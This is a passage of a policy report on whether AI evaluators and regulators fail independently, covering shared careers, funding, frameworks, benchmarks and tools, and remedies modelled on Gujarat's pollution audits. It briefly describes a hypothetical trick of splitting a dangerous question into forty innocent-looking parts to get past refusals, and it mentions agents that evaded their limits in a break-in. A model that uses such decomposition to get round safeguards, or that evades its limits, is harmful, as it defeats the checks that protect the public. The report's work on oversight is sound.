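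Public bodies can sometimes compel evidence. American congressional committees and many government agencies can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. A subpoena can reveal a worrying result that an AI company left out of its system card, though officials need some idea of what to ask for. The EU AI Office can also require access to the model itself.

The most independent evidence therefore tends to arrive late. Incidents and public testing usually come after release, and investigators often use legal powers only after something has gone wrong. In the imagined virus case, an academic might well discover the forty-question trick within weeks of the launch, without asking anyone's permission. The developer could still block the trick if it had sold access to the model only through its own servers, but not if it had let people download the model.

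## Do AI overseers share people, funders and assumptions?

Overseers that gather their own evidence can still miss the same danger if their staff hope to work for the same companies, depend on the same donors or find the same risks far-fetched. Career hopes mainly affect what overseers are willing to report, funding affects which dangers they can afford to study, and shared assumptions affect which dangers they think are worth looking for.

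### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, after leading developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, people in Washington began to argue about who those evaluators were. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for ties to the companies and to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

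METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. This addresses the charge about money, but not careers or beliefs. For example, an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

Three days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a harsher attack. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, called METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator and compared AI safety experts to people who had worked against disinformation on social media. It also objected to METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation, which it said gets more than half its funding from the federal government. But federal money would, if anything, make RAND less dependent on AI developers, so this complaint is more about politics than about independence from them.

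### Careers

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften a finding about that developer. If people at several organisations hope to work for the same developer, they may all hold back the same warning. This could well happen when only a few companies build the leading models. Loyalty to former colleagues could have the same effect on someone who isn't looking for a job.

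The Carnegie report on California's AI law, by Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues, gives a rare count of career moves. It notes new posts for six of its 18 writers and advisers. One went to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, which both build the kind of models the law covers. Another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under the law. Two joined Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

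These moves show how easily people pass between advising, developing, funding and regulating, but not that anyone slanted the report. Five of the six finished working on it before they moved, though the notes don't record when they began discussing their new jobs. We also can't infer from one group of 18 how common such moves are across the field.

Evaluators wrote their own standard for conflicts of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that published the standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page.

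The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment question in AEF-1 covers only evaluation staff's current jobs with the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

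One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An evaluator on that project was talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment on the checklist. METR had disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman found out about them, but a reader who relied on the checklist alone would not have known.

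The prospect of a job in industry may not make overseers lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that American bank examiners were tougher in the states where they most often moved into finance, perhaps because a tough examiner looks competent to a future employer. But a bank examiner could choose among thousands of banks, while an AI evaluator who offends Anthropic or OpenAI has far fewer alternatives.

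Pay also affects how tempted overseers' staff are to join AI developers. Barnes, who heads METR, has written that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top laboratories, which should make a move less tempting, although developers can also offer shares.

Government evaluators may have a different loyalty. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Political pressure could lead it to keep quiet about a danger, but would probably not have the same effect on METR.

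### Money

Evaluators have very different rules about money. The table compares METR's rules with those of Apollo Research and Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a list of its paid work. Apollo's rules come from *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Other terms or clients |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but it accepts free use of their models | Cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies |
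| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a market rate from those it evaluates | No payment that depends on results, and no other grants or investments from those it evaluates |
| Epoch AI | xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024 | METR and the British government have also been clients |

METR's rule used to be looser. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual laboratory employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR also benefits from free use of models. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits.

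Apollo's rules stop a developer from paying for a particular result, but a disappointed developer can hire someone else next time. Before 2008, credit rating agencies faced similar pressure from the firms that paid them.

An evaluator may also have ties to a developer's competitor. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, Apollo and METR as three of its first four embedded assessors (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the company from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a tie would give an evaluator more reason to raise false alarms about OpenAI than to miss dangers there.

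METR gets some of its money from other overseers. Britain's AISI funds it, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If METR misunderstands how a model could escape control, the AI Office may adopt the same mistake, so AISI, METR and the AI Office may not be three separate checks on that risk. METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a weakness in its methods could affect the oversight of all five.

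Funders can have their greatest influence before any evaluation begins, by deciding which questions get studied. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that there are ten serious dangers and three evaluators, each with enough money to study three. If a single funder has them all study the same three, seven dangers go unstudied. If each evaluator independently chooses three at random, between three and four go unstudied on average. But a single funder could also assign different dangers to each evaluator, leaving only one unstudied.

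It isn't clear which of these cases is closest to the truth. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman mapped ties among AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve members. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up supposedly independent evaluators. He acknowledges that the map is incomplete and that he made it with extensive help from AI. More importantly, a link doesn't show how much an evaluator depends on the donor or what the donor wanted it to study.

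METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but not how much each gave. The list does not include Coefficient Giving. To measure how concentrated the funding is, researchers would need to know what share of each evaluator's income comes from each donor, and trace the money in pooled funds back to the original donors.

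### A shared outlook

Experts can agree on what to fear without ever having shared an employer or a donor. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they study, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

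Haas was mainly interested in how such communities influence governments. When officials face a problem they don't understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, they turn to specialists, whose advice reflects a broader view of the world. He also warned that experts who believe their shared understanding serves the public good can still cause serious harm they didn't intend.

Parts of the AI safety field fit this definition well. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. The AI Evaluator Forum has a common standard, AEF-1, and a common project, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to embed outside evaluators. The letter had more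 than 100 signatories when it was published.

The forum as a whole fits this description less well. Bak-Coleman treats one member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, as an exception to the pattern of shared ties. Transluce, which chairs the forum, has studied how chatbots behave towards people with mental health problems, a very different concern from loss of control.

We also can't tell how often a group is wrong from the fact that it is an epistemic community. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most researchers had applied the idea narrowly to groups of scientists and examined single cases. Even taken together, single cases can't establish an error rate, though they can show how experts gained influence.

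Critics think evaluators neglect several dangers. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary. His company sells evaluations, so he has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but both problems could affect a hospital or a bank long before any model escaped control. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* lists sexual images made without consent and biased decisions alongside biological weapons, and calls for evaluators with more varied expertise.

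People inside the field also accuse each other of overlooking dangers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

A shared outlook can lead overseers to raise false alarms as well as miss real dangers. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims". If he is right, several evaluators who all warn of that danger may be repeating one mistaken belief, as intelligence agencies did about Iraq's chemical weapons. If he is wrong, an overseer who shared his view would be less likely to notice the danger.

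### Experts are scarce, and they disagree

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. This argument is strong because an independent evaluator who doesn't understand the model will miss a great deal, and much of the relevant knowledge comes from training large models, which few organisations can afford to do. A rule excluding everyone who had worked at a developer in the past 48 months would remove conflicts of interest, but it could also exclude the people most likely to think of the forty-question trick.

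People with similar backgrounds also disagree in public. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

METR again disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR accepted that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was part of the same project in which one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. This tie did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome finding, but nobody can know whether the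 review would have been harsher without it.

These disputes are better evidence that overseers reach their conclusions independently than that they decide independently which questions to ask. METR and Anthropic disagreed over how close the models were to a danger that both already took seriously. In the imagined virus case, the safety team and AISI could have argued for weeks about how to interpret the model's refusals without either thinking to split the question into parts.

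The evaluators seem to recognise this problem. In their September letter, they asked companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let these organisations publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff.

### What would show that a shared background caused a miss?

Several evaluators with similar backgrounds can miss the same danger because it is hard to find, so the miss alone doesn't show that their backgrounds caused it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities made the same programming mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard. An investigator would need to show that the evaluators had the access and time to find the danger, and that they passed over it because of something they had in common. The most convincing evidence would be a record of staff rejecting a test as far-fetched, along with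 results from an outsider who ran that test on the same model and found the danger.

Washington Mutual comes fairly close to this standard. OTS and FDIC examiners both knew about the risky lending, so their shared belief that a profitable bank deserved a good rating explains their mistake better than a lack of evidence does. The FDIC's analysts, who graded the bank lower, were in the position of the outsider.

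No AI case discussed here meets the standard. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious failure, but agents that evade their limits are close to what METR and Apollo worry about most, so it slightly supports their outlook. The Belfer Center's collection of evaluators' findings would not include dangers that everyone in the field considers implausible, so their absence isn't reassuring.

Researchers could get better evidence by planting a weakness in a model and asking people with and without experience at a frontier laboratory to look for it. If 60% of the insiders and 30% of the outsiders missed it, both invented figures, the researchers would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The forum has only twelve member organisations, so they would have to test individuals.

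The outsiders might well do worse, since they know less about how models work, so it would be more useful to compare pairs. If two insiders miss the same planted weaknesses more often than an insider and an outsider do, the outsider adds protection, even if she is the weaker tester.

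## Are AI overseers adopting the same rules and tests?

Two overseers with different staff and funders can still miss the same danger if they work from the same list of risks or run the same tests. AI companies and governments have been borrowing each other's lists since 2023, and several national institutes now test models with the same software.

### Why organisations grow alike

The American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become similar. They called the process *institutional isomorphism* and attributed it to pressure from those with power, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional training. They did not assume that becoming similar made organisations better at their work.

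New laws have led OpenAI to adopt regulators' wording. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The framework's definition of cyber risk repeats the Code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model with California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft).

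The Code probably also made OpenAI list a risk that it had set aside. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the newer document includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI still calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not set levels for it, though it has for the other risks. Two documents can therefore look similar while the work behind them still differs.

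Imitation helped spread the frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research centre. Copying was reasonable because nobody had a proven method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. But governments also pushed companies to adopt frameworks, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

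The closest thing AI overseers have to shared professional training is advice from the same small group of experts. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and its *Published company policies* offers developers sample drafts and help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that some people worked on several sets of rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an early California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped California's policy.

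Companies have also influenced government rules. Anthropic has said that the frameworks required by the EU's Code build on its own policy, and GovAI traces SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly to the companies' frameworks. When an official finds that a developer's framework matches the law, the two may therefore match because they share a source, just as the American agencies' papers on uranium from Niger went back to one foreign intelligence service.

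### What the policies cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only seven say their tests should draw out everything a model can do, which the tests in the imagined virus case failed to do.

The table counts the policies that list each danger and compares them with SB 53 and the four risks named in the EU's Code. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares the Code with SB 53.

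| Danger | Company policies, out of 12 | Named in the EU's Code? | Named in SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 11, including one that lists only malware | Yes | Only attacks without meaningful human supervision |
| Automated AI research | 6 | As part of loss of control | No |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 | Yes | Yes |
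| Large-scale manipulation | 2 | Yes | No |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | No | No |
| Harm to chatbot users' mental health | 0 | No | No |

The policies have grown more alike since METR's comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a threshold for misaligned systems, and OpenAI's newer framework includes loss of control and manipulation. Counting these documents would raise the fourth row from 4 to 6 and the fifth from 2 to 3.

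Companies may still be working on a problem that has a zero in the table. Anthropic, for example, handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on society. But an overseer who checks a company against its catastrophic-risk policy would have no reason to ask about those harms.

Developers that sign the EU's Code must follow a structured process to look for risks beyond the four it names, and their tests should include open-ended work meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) quotes both requirements. An evaluator who took them seriously might well try splitting a dangerous question into forty parts, although no list mentions that technique.

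### Similar dangers, different thresholds

The companies agree much less about when a danger becomes serious. The next table gives four leading developers' thresholds for biological weapons. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from METR's comparison, so those companies' thresholds may have changed since it was published.

| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
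| Anthropic | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| OpenAI | It gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
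| xAI | It answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | Nothing |

Three of these thresholds concern how much a model helps an attacker, while xAI's concerns how often the model answers. The imagined virus model would probably pass xAI's test, because it refuses direct requests and the forty innocent-looking questions might not be on the restricted list. It could fail the other three, but only if somebody asked it those questions.

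The thresholds for automated AI research differ too. Anthropic's applies if such research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's highest level, in its Preparedness Framework, requires about five times the pace of 2024, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. If the pace of progress tripled, Anthropic might have crossed its threshold while OpenAI had not.

Neither California nor the EU settles these differences, because both let developers choose their own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. The EU's Code requires measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

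Different thresholds give overseers some protection against making the same mistake about dangers on the common list, but they don't help with dangers that aren't on it. They also make the overseers' reports harder to compare, since two models that are both "below the threshold" may not be equally safe.

### How California's law spread

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report from experts. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure.

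New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. According to CSIS, the two laws then converged. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk, a duty to use outside evaluators, and protections for whistleblowers. They also added loss of control to the act's list of risks, as California had done. Convergence therefore closed one gap in New York's law but removed several stronger safeguards. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards California's version once it became law.

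Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law based on both (Dougherty, 2026). Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers their laws a national standard in practice. But Illinois added an annual audit, so a state can still improve a law it copies.

When one state copies another's definition, it can also copy a gap in it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered some cheaper models made by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. New York dropped this and adopted California's limit of 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous small model could now fall outside both laws. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that developers might make such models in other ways, but that would be a good reason to widen the rule rather than remove it. Europe's ordinary limit is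 ten times lower, and its AI Office can also designate models below that limit as risky. CSIS cites estimates that three models were above California's limit in May 2026 and about fifteen more were above only Europe's.

A single federal law could eventually replace the state laws. A draft bill released in June 2026 took much the same approach as the state laws to the most capable models, and its sponsors proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years.

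### One error in every report

Overseers increasingly share tools as well as rules. Britain's AISI built Inspect, free software that runs tasks on a model, records what the model does and scores the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Many evaluators also use the same public *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks such as Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology.

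Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared test has 200 questions about viruses and that overseers regard a score of 60% or higher as dangerous. A new model answers 130 correctly, or 65%. But the scoring program doesn't recognise some unusual ways of writing an answer, so it rejects one correct answer in ten. The recorded score falls to 117, or 58.5%, and the model passes.

Every overseer that uses the program will get roughly the same result. The developer may publish it in a system card, two institutes may confirm it, and a regulator may file all three reports. Averaging the reports would hardly help, because their errors are correlated. If each report has a typical random error of 3 percentage points on top of the shared error of 6.5 points, one report is typically off by 7.2 points and the average of ten by 6.6.

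An error in the questions would spread less widely than an error in Inspect itself, because Inspect users can write their own tasks. Two institutes could use it to run entirely different virus tests, but they would still share any fault in how the software runs a model or records its answers.

### What common tests are good for

Without common tests, it can be hard to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another or was just given a harder test. The international network's joint tests were partly an attempt to solve this problem. Common tools are also cheaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that wider use of Inspect would significantly lower costs for new evaluation firms, which could mean more overseers. A common list of dangers can also keep an overseer from forgetting one.

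If software has many users, one of them may also find a fault that the software's designers missed. If each user independently has a 10% chance of noticing it, at least one of ten users will do so 65% of the time, and at least one of twenty 88%. These odds are too optimistic if users assume that somebody else has checked the software. A correction also applies only to new results unless overseers rescore the old ones.

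The risk of correlated failure depends largely on whether overseers share a minimum standard or the whole method. The EU's Code mostly sets a minimum for outside evaluation, so two evaluators could meet it while asking completely different questions. Kodama and Chen note that it recommends at least 20 business days with a model before release, and access to versions with few safeguards where this is appropriate and secure. The outside evaluator in the imagined case had only two weeks.

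The table compares three arrangements, again with invented numbers. The common tests miss 20% of dangers, and each overseer's extra tests independently catch half of the dangers those miss. An overseer that relies only on its own tests misses 30%, because it has to build everything itself.

| What three overseers use | One overseer misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests only | 20% | 20% |
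| Common tests and their own extra tests | 10% | 2.5% |
| Only their own tests | 30% | 2.7% |

In the first row, a better shared method again makes the group worse. Adding separate tests gives the best result in both columns, though it takes the most resources. In practice, an overseer with little time may run only the common tests, which were meant as a minimum.

### Has convergence caused a miss?

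No AI case discussed here shows a shared framework, benchmark or testing tool causing overseers to miss a danger. The closest comparison is still the credit ratings that many financial supervisors relied on before 2008. The AI frameworks are recent, and if one did cause overseers to miss a danger, the mistake could stay hidden for as long as they all used that framework.

A fault in shared software would be easier to trace than a shared belief. Investigators could correct the scoring program, rerun it on the stored answers and see which verdicts changed. If a shared belief had led every overseer to leave out a question, there would be no stored answer to check. Investigators would have to put the question to the original model to find out whether asking it would have exposed the danger, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn that model.

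## How could overseers be made to fail independently?

Overseers that rely on the same evidence need a different remedy from overseers that rely on the same funder. Most remedies proposed for AI are untested, but economists have run a large trial of one of them in another field. The remedy was to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as AI developers will under the Illinois law. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably inventing their measurements.

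*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible factories around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to do the work properly. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

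Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system. Because the same firms behaved differently under different terms, critics of AI evaluators should perhaps examine the evaluators' contracts as closely as their staff's backgrounds.

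The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the fall. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

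Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they couldn't separate the effects of each. They tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits whom.

The trial is good evidence about auditors who could find a problem but had a reason to hide it, and much weaker evidence about auditors who don't know where to look. In the imagined virus case, a randomly assigned and well-paid evaluator could still have asked for the dangerous information in a single question, and a repeat check with the same questions would have given the same result. Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because standard equipment measures pollution, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how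 dangerous an AI model is.

Gujarat also had advantages that AI oversight lacks. It had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. Its regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off, and the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the reductions. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, also credits Gujarat's history of court-supervised regulation and broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

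### A remedy for each shared cause

Changing who pays the auditor deals with only one reason why overseers miss the same dangers. The table lists remedies for the others.

| What overseers share | Remedy | In use for AI? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's evidence | Legal access and their own computing power | The EU AI Office has legal power; most others need permission | Money, and a greater risk of leaks |
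| Earlier verdicts | Sealing a first verdict before reading anyone else's | No example among the overseers discussed here | A short delay |
| A single source that readers count several times | Labels that show where each finding came from | Partly, through evaluators' checklists | Staff time |
| Blind spots | Deliberately different methods | Partly, where a developer uses several evaluators | Results that are harder to compare |
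| Funders and career hopes | Pooled funding and cooling-off periods | Mostly proposals | Fewer eligible experts |
| The expectation that somebody else will act | A named person or body that must answer each warning | A proposal | Time spent answering false alarms |

### Paying and choosing evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the closest AI equivalent to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, and developers that opted in would pay a fee to support it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested a fund run by an independent nonprofit that would select evaluators, pay them and rotate them between companies. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose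 AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company.

A developer with something to hide could decline to opt in. Factories in the Gujarat trial couldn't choose a different auditor, but even there about three in ten filed no report in a given year, some because they were exempt or had closed.

A central pool can also become a new common cause of failure. If one clearinghouse assigns every auditor, political pressure on it could affect them all. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Accreditation could have a similar effect if it trained every auditor to use the same methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than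 people.

Pooled funding doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and the industry. Such periods would make experts even scarcer.

One compromise comes from medicine, where, according to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could suggest tests for an OpenAI model and leave the verdict to colleagues, so that the evaluator keeps the person most likely to think of the forty-question trick.

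AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, is the nearest thing to a working standard for independence. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, have enough time and computing power to explore, and control their methods and how their results are presented. The developer must also have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

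Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that METR's report on risks at several developers credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, one of those developers, and that the report's checklist didn't mention this.

Even without these gaps, AEF-1 would cover only the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. Two evaluators could meet the standard while sharing a donor, a bank of questions and a grading model. The checklist could include another item on what an evaluator has in common with others that examined the same model.

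### Access and computing power

Greater access lets an overseer gather evidence that the developer didn't select. Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance, and at the higher levels auditors would examine more of the company, including how it trains its models and makes safety decisions.

The levels describe how thorough one audit is, so they don't show whether a second would add anything. Two audits at the same level could miss the same danger. But better access gives auditors more ways to differ. Auditors who can only send questions to a model can differ only in what they ask. With full access, one could read the training records while another studies the model's internal activity.

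Independence also depends on computing power. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings and found that teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the researchers classified the projects themselves, but the finding is plausible because a team that depends on free credits has to stop when the provider withdraws them.

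The cost can be high, as METR's $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation shows. An overseer's own computers also help only if it has a copy of the model, which the developers of the leading closed models rarely share. The legal right of access that the House of Commons committee wants for AISI would therefore have to include a copy of the model, not just a connection to the developer's servers.

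### Sealed verdicts and labelled sources

Overseers could prevent an information cascade by each depositing a dated verdict with a third party before reading anyone else's. They could then compare results and change their minds, but a record of their first opinions would remain. In the earlier example, a majority of nine overseers who couldn't see each other's verdicts was wrong half as often as a long line of overseers who could.

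None of the AI proposals discussed here includes sealed verdicts. The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest by asking developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. But an evaluator who drops a worry after reading a reassuring report will have no difference to share.

Each report could carry a source label stating who ran the tests, which version of the model they tested, whose questions and which grader they used, and which earlier reports they had read. A minister with four reassuring reports on the imagined virus model could then see that two of them contained no new tests. American intelligence agencies adopted similar rules after the mistakes about Iraq.

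The AEF-1 checklist already records some of an evaluator's ties and terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be open about their methods and access. Brundage and colleagues would also have findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so an old pass would not count as evidence about a model that the developer has since changed.

### Deliberately different methods

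Sealed verdicts and labels can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for. To find one, overseers need methods that fail on different dangers, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. Even the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's.

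A government or developer that hires two evaluators could ask the second to use none of the first's questions, or to spend half its time on dangers the first left out. Without such instructions, sensible evaluators may well make the same choices. According to UK AISI, France's AI institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by working out which results would matter to a decision. That is good advice for one institute, but if ten follow it separately, they may all choose the same tests.

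Apollo Research proposes that evaluators inside a company should try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. This gives evaluators a clear task, and a specific claim is easier to test than a general impression of safety. But the developer's choice of claims then determines what they test. If the developer has claimed only that its model refuses dangerous requests, an evaluator could confirm the claim without testing for dangers it doesn't cover. At least one evaluator should therefore be free to ignore the claims.

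### Answering every warning

A warning is of little use if everyone who receives it expects somebody else to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing evaluators' findings. The developer would then publish a plan stating which recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress.

An employee may be unwilling to embarrass the company, so a government body would be a better recipient for the most serious warnings. It would need some power over the developer, because otherwise it could only read the warnings.

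Answering false alarms would take time, but the number of warnings looks manageable. The Belfer Center's collection contains 211 possible safety hazards from about three and a half years, or five a month across the industry. A few specialists could probably answer each one publicly, although there would be more to answer if overseers got better at finding hazards.

Naming a responsible body can also reduce shirking before there is any warning. If AISI knows that it alone must test for biological weapons, it can't assume that another overseer will do so. But assigning each danger to only one overseer removes the backup, so each danger needs at least two named overseers.

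### Measuring correlation with planted faults

To find out whether these remedies work, researchers would need to measure how often overseers miss the same dangers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which suggested that an employer could test a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues used repeat measurements instead, which suited pollution. Planted faults suit AI better, because the people who plant a fault know the right answer even though no instrument can measure it.

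Researchers could train weaknesses into copies of a model, such as a willingness to answer a dangerous question if someone splits it into smaller ones. They would mix these copies with ordinary ones, give them all to several overseers and record which weaknesses each one missed. For example, two overseers might each examine 100 planted faults.

| | Second overseer catches it | Second overseer misses it |
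|---|---|---|
| First overseer catches it | 70 | 10 |
| First overseer misses it | 5 | 15 |

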